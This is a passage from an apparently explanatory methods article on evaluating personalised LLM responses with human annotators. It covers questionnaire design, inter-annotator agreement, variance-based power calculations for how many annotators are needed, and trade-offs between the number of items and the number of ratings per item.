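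Okite and colleagues also measured how often this happens by taking questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly without a preference and asking them again with one. The model failed to follow the preference in only 0.6 per cent of cases, according to an LLM judge, but it got 5.0 per cent of the answers wrong. Someone who checked only whether it followed preferences would have missed nearly all the failures. The 5.0 per cent leaves out any answers that went from wrong to right, so it isn't a net fall in accuracy. The researchers call a response robust only if it is correct and follows the preference. If the preference is irrelevant to the question, only correctness counts.

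Finally, Ana prefers A and doesn't notice the missing step. Earlier research cited in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) suggests that this kind of mistake is common. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that human feedback gives too little weight to factual errors and that assertive responses bias it. Li and co-authors found that people were less sensitive to errors and favoured responses that shared their stance. If this holds for personalised responses, a confident tone can raise scores for accuracy as well as liking. Asking annotators to be careful may not be enough, so the team should give them a list of the necessary facts or have an expert check the facts.

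### What order to ask in

A sensible order for the questions is the annotator's own preference, the user's preference, whether each response follows the request, and accuracy. None of these studies compared different orders, so this one is based on what annotators know at each step. Annotators can say what they like without seeing the user's request, and seeing it might influence them. Accuracy comes last because an annotator who has just read that kidney beans need boiling can no longer react as a cook who didn't know. Putting each question on its own screen, with no way back, stops annotators from changing earlier answers.

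Liking a response may make people rate its other qualities more generously, which psychologists call a halo effect. Kirk and colleagues' results are consistent with one. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite response had performed on qualities such as good writing, and then how much each quality had influenced their choice. The two sets of ratings were strongly correlated, except for safety. Participants may have chosen responses for the qualities they did well on, or they may have liked a response overall and then given high ratings to everything, including how much each quality had influenced them.

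A team with the budget for more annotators can have one group answer the two preference questions and another answer the questions about the request and accuracy. The second group never says which response it likes, so it has no earlier choice to defend. A cheaper check is to reverse the question order for a random quarter of the items. If A wins 60 per cent of personal preferences when that question comes first and 48 per cent when it comes last, and there are enough items to rule out chance, the order is affecting the result.

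A warning about inconsistent answers can catch a wrong click, but it may also persuade annotators to change an honest answer, because people can sincerely prefer a response that fails a criterion. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had 599 people compare responses from AI assistants that handle private information. They ticked boxes to show which responses leaked or omitted information, and chose the response they preferred. The interface displayed a warning if, for example, they preferred the only response they had marked as leaking sensitive information, though they could dismiss it. A team studying the gap between liking and quality should save the first answer and ask for a reason instead of showing a warning.

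### Agreement on narrow and open questions

It seems natural that people would agree more about whether a response follows a request than about which response they like. Figures from three papers on personalisation appear to support this:

| What people judged | Whose answers the researchers compared | Amount judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a response scored on a rubric (Guo and colleagues) | Two people | 20 responses | κ = 0.77 |
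| Whether a response followed a preference (Okite and colleagues) | The majority vote of four people and an LLM | 200 responses | κ = 0.85 |
| Which response they preferred, given one of the user's attributes (Zhang, Liu and August) | Three people | 367 combinations of item and attribute | Weighted κ = 0.310 |

These figures can't establish that narrow questions cause higher agreement, because the studies differ in several other ways.

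Using a majority vote can by itself make a large difference to kappa. Suppose three people each give the right yes-or-no answer 85 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and half of the responses follow the preference. Any two of them will agree on 74.5 per cent of the responses, for a kappa of 0.49. Their majority vote will be right about 94 per cent of the time, so an LLM that never makes a mistake would reach a kappa of 0.88 with it.

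The choice of responses also matters. Okite and colleagues drew their 200 examples from across the range of the LLM judge's ratings, so the set included both good and bad responses. This was sensible, because strong models rarely ignored the preference and a random sample might have contained only a few failures. But the kappa of 0.85 was measured on that selected set and could be quite different for a random one.

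The scales also differed. Okite and colleagues' annotators judged each response yes or no and scored it from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the LLM's five-point ratings to yes or no by counting 3, 4 and 5 as following the preference, so a partial attempt and a perfect one both became "yes". Guo and colleagues' annotators used a five-point scale, which leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no verdict does.

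Guo and colleagues' kappa of 0.77 is also very imprecise. If the two people would have agreed by chance on about a quarter of the responses, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.55 to 0.99. The two ends of that interval would support different descriptions of how well people agree on this rubric.

Röttger and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to the three groups at random and all three labelled the same posts. Detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 for the same question, so naming a criterion is not enough to make a question narrow. People may also be able to judge a broad quality consistently if the rubric defines it well. Guo and colleagues compared human scores with an LLM judge's on 100 responses and found similar correlations for following the preference (0.89) and general answer quality (0.85).

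### What ties say about vague criteria

HUMAINE, a study by Petrova and colleagues, shows how much the criterion affects whether people can pick a winner. More than 23,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom chatted with two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall. They declared a tie 65 per cent of the time on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" but only 10 per cent of the time on the overall winner. Across age groups, the tie rate was 17 to 20 per cent for communication style and 32 to 39 per cent for task performance and reasoning.

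These rates affect how many judgements an evaluation needs. For annotators to pick a winner 350 times, a team would need to collect about 390 judgements on the overall question and 1,000 on trust, ethics and safety.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations gave people little to judge. The second explanation seems likely for many of the chats. Nearly 9 per cent were about sports, for example, and such chats rarely test a model's ethics. The researchers recommend testing such qualities with special scenarios, such as requests for advice in high-stakes situations.

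Vague wording may also have contributed to the ties. "Trust, Ethics & Safety" covers reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so someone who found one model more transparent and the other safer might reasonably have declared a tie. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, since "overall winner" is even vaguer and produced the fewest ties. People can use any difference they notice to choose an overall winner, but to choose a winner on a named quality, they need to notice a difference in that quality. A low tie rate therefore shows that people found it easy to choose, but not that they were all judging the same thing.

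The three answer options made ties harder to interpret, because a tie could mean that both models did equally well, that the person couldn't tell, or that the quality never came up. *CommunityBench* also used "tie" both for two equally good responses and for two equally bad ones. A team can avoid this by offering separate options for "about the same", "I can't tell" and "doesn't apply". Kirk and colleagues let people mark a quality as not applicable to the conversation.

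Adding criteria doesn't guarantee that people will judge them separately. In a pilot study for HUMAINE, 514 people rated their conversations on 30 scales. Petrova and colleagues used factor analysis, a way of finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together, to test whether the scales measured five distinct qualities. They estimated the correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning at 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so this was a sign that the ratings did not distinguish the two qualities, and the researchers merged them. The models that reasoned well may also have done the tasks well, or people may have given similar scores for both without thinking about them separately.

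A team can test whether annotators judge accuracy and tone separately by editing some responses. For example, it could change only the oven temperature in a pleasant, well-written recipe to a wrong one. If accuracy scores fall and tone scores stay the same, annotators are judging the two separately. If neither score changes, they have missed the error.

### Objections to rubrics

One criticism of the strict approach, in which annotators follow a detailed rubric, is that a rubric can turn its author's taste into a standard. Two of Guo and colleagues' scales are examples. On their scale for awareness of a preference, a response can't score 4 or 5 unless it mentions the preference and states it correctly. A response that silently leaves out mushrooms for somebody who hates them can't score above 3, even though some users would like it better than one that announces, "Since you dislike mushrooms...".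 On the scale for answer quality, the top score is for responses that are detailed and offer several ideas, but a user who asked for short answers may want neither.

Röttger and colleagues' main reply to this kind of criticism is that other people can read written guidelines, disagree with them and suggest changes, which is impossible when every annotator has a private definition of quality.

A pilot with target users, like the one for checking stand-ins, can also test a rubric. If users often choose the lower-scoring of two responses, the rubric needs revising. Who writes the rubric also matters. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can disregard minority views if marginalised people don't help write them.

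Critics can also point out that training produces agreement even when the rubric is poor. Guo and colleagues' annotators were students who had contributed to the project. Their agreement shows that people close to the project could apply the rubric consistently, but outsiders might read it differently.

This is a weak argument against training, though, because untrained annotators can share biases too, and their disagreements are harder to trace. The team can have people who didn't write the rubric apply it to new items, and include some responses with planted faults. If the annotators agree and also catch the faults, that is much better evidence than agreement alone.

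The hardest problem to fix is that a list of criteria can leave out something users care about, and users may not be able to name it in advance. Kirk and colleagues asked participants before their conversations to rate how important various qualities were to them. These ratings correlated only weakly with the qualities participants later gave as reasons for choosing a response. Kirk and colleagues say the conversations, the models or the task design may explain this, so it doesn't prove that people misjudge their own preferences. It is still a reason not to rely entirely on what users say they want.

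For this reason, the four-question design keeps the open questions alongside the criteria. When annotators think the user would prefer a response that fails the criteria, their comments may show what the rubric is missing. Collecting comments at scale is practical, as Community Alignment shows, where 44 per cent of annotations include a written explanation. Rubrics also never remove all personal judgement. Röttger and colleagues note that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own views, and recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work.

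### A model instruction sheet

The sheet below is for the kidney-bean item. For other items, the team would replace the user's request, the definition of following it and the list of necessary steps.

A questionnaire can separate liking from quality by asking about them on different screens and not letting annotators return to an earlier one. Suppose annotators see two responses to a question about cooking beans, typed by a user who has told the assistant, "Keep answers short." The first screen asks, "Which response would you rather get if you had typed the question?" Annotators can choose for any reason, including tone and length. The second asks, "Which response do you think this user would rather get?" It reminds annotators that their own taste may be different and asks for a one-sentence reason. Both screens allow a tie, and the second also allows "I can't tell." On the last two screens,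 annotators judge each response separately, and their answers don't have to favour the response they preferred. The third screen asks, "Does the response follow the request to keep answers short?" Annotators answer "yes" if every sentence gives a step or warning that the user needs, "no" if the response includes background, stories or optional extras, or that the request doesn't apply to this question. They ignore whether the recipe is correct and whether they like it. The fourth screen asks whether the response makes a false statement and whether it leaves out a step that a safe recipe needs. It lists those steps: soak the beans, drain them, boil them hard in fresh water for at least ten minutes, then cook them until soft. Annotators may also look things up, and they ignore the response's length, tone and confidence. They can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and if they answer "yes",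 they copy the false statement or name the missing step.

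## Working out how many annotators are needed

The cooking team now has to decide how many people should answer its questions. The number depends mainly on annotator variance, which is how much annotators differ in how far they rate one system above the other. A few people are enough if nearly everyone prefers A by about the same amount, but if some clearly prefer A and others B, a small group's average depends on who happens to be in it.

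### Three sources of error

Suppose annotators score both responses to each prompt from 1 to 5, and the team subtracts B's score from A's. The gap that annotator r gives on item i has four parts:

d_ri = δ + a_r + b_i + e_ri

- δ is the average gap over everybody who might have taken part and every prompt the team might have used. This is what the team wants to know.
- a_r is the annotator's lean. Somebody who likes A's style half a point more than most people do has a lean of 0.5.
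- b_i is the item's effect, because some prompts suit A better than others. If each system writes only one response per prompt, this includes the luck of a good or bad draft.
- e_ri is everything left over, including slips and reactions peculiar to one person and one prompt, such as a cook who hates coriander meeting a recipe full of it.

The leans have variance σ²A (the annotator variance), the item effects σ²I and the leftovers σ²E.

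Now let R annotators judge N items and give T ratings in total, counting one person's verdict on one pair as one rating. If they share the work evenly, the average gap equals δ plus the average of R leans, N item effects and T leftovers. Averaging R independent quantities divides their variance by R, and the variances of independent parts add up, so:

variance of the average gap = σ²A/R + σ²I/N + σ²E/T

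The square root of this is the standard error, which describes how far the average typically falls from δ.

Adding prompts reduces the second term, and the ratings on them reduce the third. The first term contains neither N nor T, so more prompts cannot make up for too few annotators.

Subtracting an annotator's score for one system from their score for the other removes their general harshness, but not a tendency to favour one system. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) make the same distinction for psychology experiments in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. When participants experience both conditions, variation in how strongly they respond to the condition adds error to the comparison, but variation in their average scores does not.

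*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fits a model that accounts for how generously each annotator scores overall, then calculates how reliable a conversation's average score is with about five annotators. This suits a study of individual conversations, but a comparison of systems also has to account for annotators who favour different systems.

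### A worked example

Let σ²A = 0.16, σ²I = 0.25 and σ²E = 1, with a total of 600 ratings on 200 items. The annotator variance, σ²A, gives annotators' leans a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If people prefer A by 0.3 points on average and their leans are normally distributed, about 23 per cent still prefer B.

| Design | σ²A/R | σ²I/N | σ²E/T | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 annotators, 200 items each | 0.0533 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.237 |
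| 3 annotators, 400 items each | 0.0533 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.234 |
| 30 annotators, 20 items each | 0.0053 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.091 |

Doubling the items, and so the number of ratings, reduces the error by about 1 per cent, while spreading the original 600 ratings over thirty people reduces it by more than 60 per cent.

Asking the same three people to rate everything again would help even less, because it would reduce only the part of σ²E that comes from slips. LLM judges show a similar pattern. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored emotional-support conversations and found that the noise between different LLM judges (1.439) was about 15 times the noise from running one judge twice (0.095).

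A team that treats all 600 ratings as independent would calculate the variance as (0.16 + 0.25 + 1)/600, for a standard error of about 0.05. With three annotators, the true standard error is nearly five times as large. If A and B were equally good, a test based on the smaller figure would show a significant difference about 69 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. With thirty annotators the rate would still be about 30 per cent, so the analysis has to account for differences between annotators even when there are many of them.

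### Evidence that ignoring annotators misleads

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured this problem with real ratings. They recruited 60 people for each task to score summaries from five sources on a seven-point scale, then fitted a model of how the annotators differed in harshness and in which system they preferred. They used the model to simulate studies with 100 documents and three ratings per summary, in which all systems were equally good, and applied the usual significance tests.

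With three annotators in total, the tests found a difference that did not exist in about 40 per cent of trials. With 60 annotators, the false-positive rate was still about three percentage points too high. When Steen and Markert simulated real differences and used suitable tests, the chance of detecting them dropped sharply with only a few annotators.

Their data also show that a comparison of systems can be reliable despite low agreement, because averaging over many annotators can remove most of the disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha for coherence scores was only 0.22, but when they split the study into random halves with no annotators or documents in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96.

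A second set of simulations is based on safety and toxicity ratings. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. They simulated two models that predict the annotators' ratings, randomly altered a fraction of one model's ratings, and checked whether a test could distinguish the two models.

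When they altered 20 per cent of the ratings, a comparison of accuracy became significant with 25,000 ratings if they ignored who had given each one, but not even with 50,000 if they kept each person's ratings together. The exact numbers apply to their simulated models, but ignoring annotators' identities would make other comparisons look too certain for the same reason.

### Clustered standard errors

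A clustered standard error accounts for related observations by treating them as a group, or cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for LLM benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, but on another it was only 1.10 times as large.

Miller's clusters are groups of questions, but the same formula works with annotators as clusters:

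SE = (1/T) × √[ Σ_r ( Σ_i (d_ri − d̄) )² ]

The inner sum adds up how far one annotator's answers fall from the overall average d̄, and the outer sum runs over annotators.

In the original cooking example, Ana, Ben and Chloe chose A on 30, 35 and 25 of 50 items. Counting a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the average is 0.6, or 30 of 50 items. Ana is at the average, Ben is five choices above it and Chloe is five below. The formula gives √(0 + 25 + 25)/150 = 0.047, compared with 0.040 if the team treats all 150 choices as independent.

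The formula is unreliable with so few clusters, so this small correction may be too small. A safer method treats the three annotators' win rates of 60, 70 and 50 per cent as three observations. Their standard deviation is 10 points, so the standard error is 10/√3 ≈ 5.8 points. With only three observations, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval runs from about 35 to 85 per cent, compared with 52 to 68 when differences between annotators were ignored. It still leaves out the uncertainty about prompts, because all three annotators judged the same 50 prompts.

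Software is making these corrections easier. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for clustered standard errors in model evaluation, and its main example of a cluster is a set of repeated responses to one item. A team with human ratings has to record which annotator gave each rating and tell the software to use that information. Steen and Markert recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between annotators and between items along with the difference between systems.

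### Where the method comes from

Researchers who evaluate LLMs often treat prompts as a sample but a few annotators as a fixed measuring instrument. Psychologists had earlier made the opposite mistake. They treated participants as a sample of people but often drew conclusions about words in general from one fixed list. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that the words are a sample too. In follow-up simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that tests allowing for only one of the two samples could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

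Judd and colleagues provide models and power calculations for studies that sample both annotators and prompts, following a method they published in 2014. The formula also shows why a study needs enough prompts. With only 200 prompts, as in the worked example, the standard error would still be √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035 even with unlimited annotators and ratings.

Educational testing has its own version, called generalizability theory, which splits measurement error by source, such as raters and exam tasks. Researchers first run a G ("generalizability") study to estimate how much error comes from each source, then a D ("decision") study to calculate how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of raters or tasks. The cooking team would estimate 0.16, 0.25 and 1 from data in its G study, then compare three annotators with thirty in its D study.

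*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied this to LLMs that mark essays. Two experienced examiners and seven LLMs scored 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall, although the LLMs were reasonably consistent in some conditions, particularly on story-writing tasks. Combining human and LLM scores improved reliability. The study shows how to plan an evaluation from variance components, but two examiners are too few to estimate well how much examiners in general differ.

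### From a pilot to a number

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65 per cent of people always prefer one to the other. A study of 100 people has a better than 80 per cent chance of finding a significant preference, while a study of 25 has about a 30 per cent chance. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 (72 per cent) choose the same system, so any study of that size that detects the preference also overestimates it.

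The cooking team can plan its study in four steps:

1. Run a pilot in which ten to twenty annotators rate the same 40 or so items.
2. Estimate σ²A, σ²I and σ²E.
3. Decide on D, the smallest gap that would matter. If the team would switch systems for an improvement of 0.3 points but not for less, D is 0.3.
4. Solve for R.

For the second step, if ten annotators rate 40 items, the team calculates each annotator's average gap and then the variance of those ten averages. This variance contains σ²A plus σ²E/40, because averaging over 40 items doesn't fully cancel the leftovers. If it is 0.185 and σ²E is 1, the annotator variance σ²A is 0.185 − 1/40 = 0.16. The variance of the 40 item averages contains σ²I plus σ²E/10. The team can estimate σ²E from the variation that remains after removing each annotator's and each item's average, or fit a mixed-effects model to estimate all three variances.

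For 80 per cent power with the usual 5 per cent significance level, D has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Rearranging the variance formula gives:

R ≈ σ²A / [ (D/2.8)² − σ²I/N − σ²E/T ] + 2

The two extra annotators roughly compensate for estimating the spread of leans from the study itself. In the example, (0.3/2.8)² is 0.0115, and subtracting the item and leftover terms leaves 0.0086. Dividing 0.16 by that gives 18.7, and adding two gives 20.7, so the team needs 21 annotators.

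The table keeps the 200 items and 600 ratings and changes the annotator variance and the smallest gap that matters:

| Annotator variance (standard deviation of leans) | D = 0.5 | D = 0.3 | D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (0.1 points) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.04 (0.2 points) | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| 0.16 (0.4 points) | 8 | 21 | 76 |
| 0.36 (0.6 points) | 15 | 45 | 167 |

For a gap of 0.15 points, no number of annotators would be enough, because the item and leftover terms already account for all the error the team can allow. The team would need more items or more ratings, and how to divide a budget between them is a separate decision. These numbers are for one overall result. Reporting a separate result for each group of users requires enough annotators in every group.

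Real studies often don't fit the formula, because some annotators do more work than others and pairwise choices produce wins and ties instead of scores. Card and colleagues recommend simulation in these cases. The team writes a short program that generates artificial ratings with a known gap and realistic variances, runs the planned analysis on them, and repeats this many times. The power is the proportion of runs that find a significant difference in the right direction.

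### Why a pilot of three is too small

A pilot with three annotators provides only three leans, and the variance of three numbers depends largely on chance. If leans follow a bell curve, the pilot has a 39 per cent chance of estimating σ²A at less than half its true value. A team that estimated 0.08 when the true value was 0.16 would recruit 12 people instead of 21, and its power would be under 60 per cent instead of 80. Having the three annotators rate more items would not fix this, because there would still be only three leans. An estimate of zero is also quite possible, and it would not mean that people in general agree.

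One way to allow for this is to plan for a pessimistic value. The Small S Scientist blog post *planning for precision* (2017) does something similar when choosing numbers of participants and items. It sets a target margin of error and adds an allowance, so that the estimated margin has, say, an 80 per cent chance of being no larger than the target.

Applied to the pilot, the idea is to use a value of σ²A that the truth has only a 20 per cent chance of exceeding, in the sense of a one-sided 80 per cent confidence limit. Suppose the pilot estimate is 0.16 and D is 0.3:

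| Annotators in the pilot | Annotator variance to plan for | Annotators needed in the main study |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 86 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 34 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 28 |

A small pilot would use seven fewer people but could lead the team to recruit 52 extra annotators later. These figures are slightly optimistic because they don't account for the noise that remains in each annotator's average.

### How large annotator variance is in practice

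Card and colleagues estimated variances from several large sets of human ratings, covering tasks such as summarisation and translation. From these they chose a low-variance and a high-variance setting. Converted to gaps on a five-point scale, their values look like this:

| Setting | σ²A | σ²I | σ²E | Annotators needed for D = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 5 |
| Worked example | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 21 |
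| High variance | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.16 | 33 |

The last column again assumes 200 items and 600 ratings. Card and colleagues say the high-variance setting is typical of most of their datasets, so the invented value of 0.16 is not extreme. The conversion is done as if their annotator and item figures described the gap between two systems. Some of their fitted models instead measure each system's distance from the average, in which case the variance of the gap could be larger.

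Among the experiments Card and colleagues surveyed from a 2019 language-processing conference, 57 per cent collected three ratings per item, and three was also the most common number of different annotators. With three annotators and 100 items in the high-variance setting, their simulations had adequate power only for gaps of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The variance formula gives 0.19. The simulations overstate the power of small studies because they used a significance threshold of 1.96, which is too lenient for three annotators.

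These ratings concern the general quality of text from older systems. Annotator variance could well be higher when people choose the personalised response they would like for themselves, since personalisation matters most where tastes differ. It could be lower when they check whether a response follows a clear request. A team should therefore use the table only to choose the size of its pilot, and calculate the number of annotators separately for preference and for following the request.

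### When a few annotators are enough

A narrow criterion can make annotator variance very small. For example, it is nearly a matter of fact whether a kidney-bean recipe tells the cook to boil the beans for ten minutes, so three or four careful people may be enough to establish how often each system includes that step. The team should still confirm in a pilot that the variance is small, because Röttger and colleagues found that naming a criterion does not by itself make people agree.

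Detecting a large difference also takes fewer annotators. With an annotator variance of 0.16, four annotators are enough to detect a gap of a full point. Before the study, the team needs a reason to expect such a gap, such as a pilot or earlier results with similar systems. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the difference a study found, which can make a lucky result look like the product of a strong design.

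Finally, a team may only want to know what particular people think. Suppose three nutritionists must approve every recipe that a health service's assistant gives out, and the service wants to know which system they prefer. These three are the whole population of interest, so the formula no longer needs σ²A/R. With 200 items and 600 ratings, the standard error falls from 0.24 to 0.05, which makes "Our three nutritionists prefer A by 0.3 points" a precise finding. A claim about nutritionists in general would still need the σ²A/R term, and its standard error would be 0.24.

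## Dividing a fixed budget between items and ratings per item

Once the cooking team knows how many annotators it needs, it has to decide how many of them should rate each item. If it can pay for 1,000 ratings, annotators could judge 1,000 items once each (N × K = 1,000 × 1), 200 items five times each (200 × 5) or 50 items twenty times each (50 × 20).

With a pool of 20 people, each annotator judges 50 items in all three designs. In the 1,000 × 1 design, no two people see the same item, while in the 50 × 20 design, everybody sees the same 50. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares the choice to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000 people can each try one meal or 20 people can each try the same 50 meals. The analogy changes both the number of people and how much their items overlap, but a team can choose these separately.

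If the team wants the average gap between A and B, the variance formula from the previous section favours K = 1. With the variances from its worked example, the standard errors are:

| Design | 20 annotators, 50 ratings each | 100 annotators, 10 ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.096 | 0.053 |
| 200 × 5 | 0.101 | 0.062 |
| 50 × 20 | 0.118 | 0.087 |

With a pool of 20 annotators, moving from one rating per item to five increases the error very little. Recruiting 100 annotators instead of 20 reduces the error more than any change in the number of ratings per item. But some evaluations need to measure how people divide on an item, which requires more than one rating per item.

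### How *Forest vs Tree* tested the trade-off

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the split of a fixed budget between items and ratings per item that best distinguishes two models. Testing this with real annotators would take far more ratings than their lab could afford, so they simulated annotators using five sets of real ratings. These covered the toxicity of social media comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), the offensiveness of texts (D3code) and two questions about job-related tweets.

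Each simulation worked like this:

1. For every item, the program drew the share of people who would give each answer. For example, 70 per cent might call a comment toxic. The researchers chose the distribution of these shares to fit the real dataset.
2. It drew K human ratings from those shares.
3. It drew K responses for model A from the same shares, which made A as faithful to human opinion as a model can be.
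4. It drew K responses for model B after mixing the shares with random noise. If the noise put the toxic share at 20 per cent and made up 30 per cent of the mixture, B would call the comment toxic 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 55 per cent of the time.
5. It scored both models against the human ratings and calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if neither model were better.

A is better by construction, so a good design should produce a low p-value. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, values of K from 1 to 500, four noise levels and four metrics, or ways of scoring a model:

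- Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer.
- Total variation adds up the differences between the share of people and the share of model responses giving each answer.
- Wins counts the items on which one model has the lower total variation.
- KL divergence also compares the shares, and heavily penalises a model that rarely gives an answer many people give.

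The toxic comment shows why the best design depends on the metric. With one rating and one response from each model, A matches the human answer 58 per cent of the time and B 52 per cent. With 500 of each, the majority answer will nearly always be "toxic" for the humans and both models, so A and B get the same accuracy score. Their total variation scores still differ, because B's share of "toxic" responses is 15 points too low.

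### What 1,000 ratings could detect

The table gives the smallest budget that produced a p-value of 0.05 or less with 30 per cent noise. The value of K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget is in brackets.

| Ratings simulated | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
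| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

On at least one metric, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset. Pandita and colleagues report that the smallest budgets almost always came with more than 10 ratings per item, and they conclude that the usual three to five are often too few. The best split depended mainly on the metric. Many items with one or two ratings each usually worked best for accuracy, while far more ratings per item worked best for total variation.

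Copying the large values of K directly would be a mistake. A budget of 1,000 with K = 120 covers about eight comments, and a budget of 250 with K = 240 covers a single tweet. So few items can work in the simulation because noise affects B in the same general way on every item. Real systems often fail on particular kinds of prompt, and eight prompts would probably miss most of them. The researchers say they did not explore other kinds of noise or check their results by collecting new ratings.

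The best K may also depend on whether the team wants to estimate the gap between models precisely or only to show that a gap exists. For total variation, the lowest p-values came at K between 40 and 240, but the narrowest confidence intervals came at K between 1 and 8. Raising K widened the interval but also increased the measured gap.

Smaller differences need much larger budgets. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran similar simulations for numerical ratings, using seven datasets. They made model B worse by shifting its average rating on each item by a random amount up to a set limit. For the toxicity data, the smallest sufficient budget was 500 ratings when the limit was 0.2, 2,000 when it was 0.1 and 10,000 when it was 0.05. These figures are for mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's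 mean rating and the human mean.

Homan and colleagues found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many metrics. With 1,000 items, mean absolute error required at least 25 ratings per item. They conclude that more items are better than more ratings per item when the metric counts wins, although in many of their simulations 100 ratings per item gave the lowest p-value for wins too.

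### When the same people rate many items

Both sets of simulations treat every rating as if a different person had given it. In their May 2026 follow-up, Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings and tracked annotators across items. For DICES, they compared two ways of sampling annotators. One used the same group's ratings for every conversation. The other drew annotators separately for each conversation and did not track who had rated what.

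With 5,000 ratings and 30 per cent of B's responses altered, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when annotators were tracked and 0.019 when they weren't. Both results are significant at the 0.05 level, but tracking annotators brought the p-value much closer to that threshold.

Tracking made a bigger difference for the toxicity data, where the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, the budget needed for accuracy rose fivefold, from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The budget also rose fivefold for three of the other seven metrics and doubled for three more.

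For example, an annotator who calls nearly everything toxic affects all 20 comments in her batch, so replacing her with a lenient annotator could change all 20 results in the same direction. A simulation that draws annotators separately for each comment uses her for some comments and lenient annotators for others, so their differences largely cancel out. The simulation therefore makes the result look more stable than it would be if the team repeated the study with new annotators.

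Accounting for annotators can also raise the best number of ratings per item (K). With mean absolute error as the metric, the best K rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. But raising K only helps with differences between annotators if the extra ratings come from extra people.

### The case for one rating per item

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study binary classifiers, which give one of two answers, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". The correct answer is the one that most of the annotator population would give, and each annotator gives it with probability above one half. They prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers.

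In a simplified example, suppose each annotator is right 75 per cent of the time and one classifier is 10 percentage points more accurate than the other. Wrong labels sometimes favour the worse classifier, so the expected measured gap is only 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 times the true gap, or 5 points. A majority vote of three annotators is right about 84 per cent of the time, which raises the expected measured gap to 6.9 points, 1.375 times the gap with one annotator.

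If each item gets one label instead of three, the same budget covers three times as many items. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so it falls by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73. This is more than the factor of 1.375 by which voting increases the gap, and with three labels that factor stays below 1.5 however accurate the annotators are. With five labels per item, voting increases the gap by a factor of 1.59, but using those labels on five times as many items reduces random error by a factor of 2.24.

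The full proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked almost five billion combinations of settings, many with small budgets, and found no meaningful exceptions under their assumptions. One assumption is that labelling errors do not favour the worse classifier. This could be false if, for instance, that classifier had trained on part of the test set and learned the annotators' mistakes. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for items that are expensive to obtain, and for teams that need a classifier's exact accuracy more than a ranking.

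Steen and Markert reached a similar conclusion about AI-written summaries. On the same budget, collecting one annotation per summary ranked systems more reliably than collecting several, and had more power to detect differences. Rating summaries is closer to the cooking team's problem than labelling toxicity is, although these summaries were not personalised.

### A majority answer or the spread of opinion

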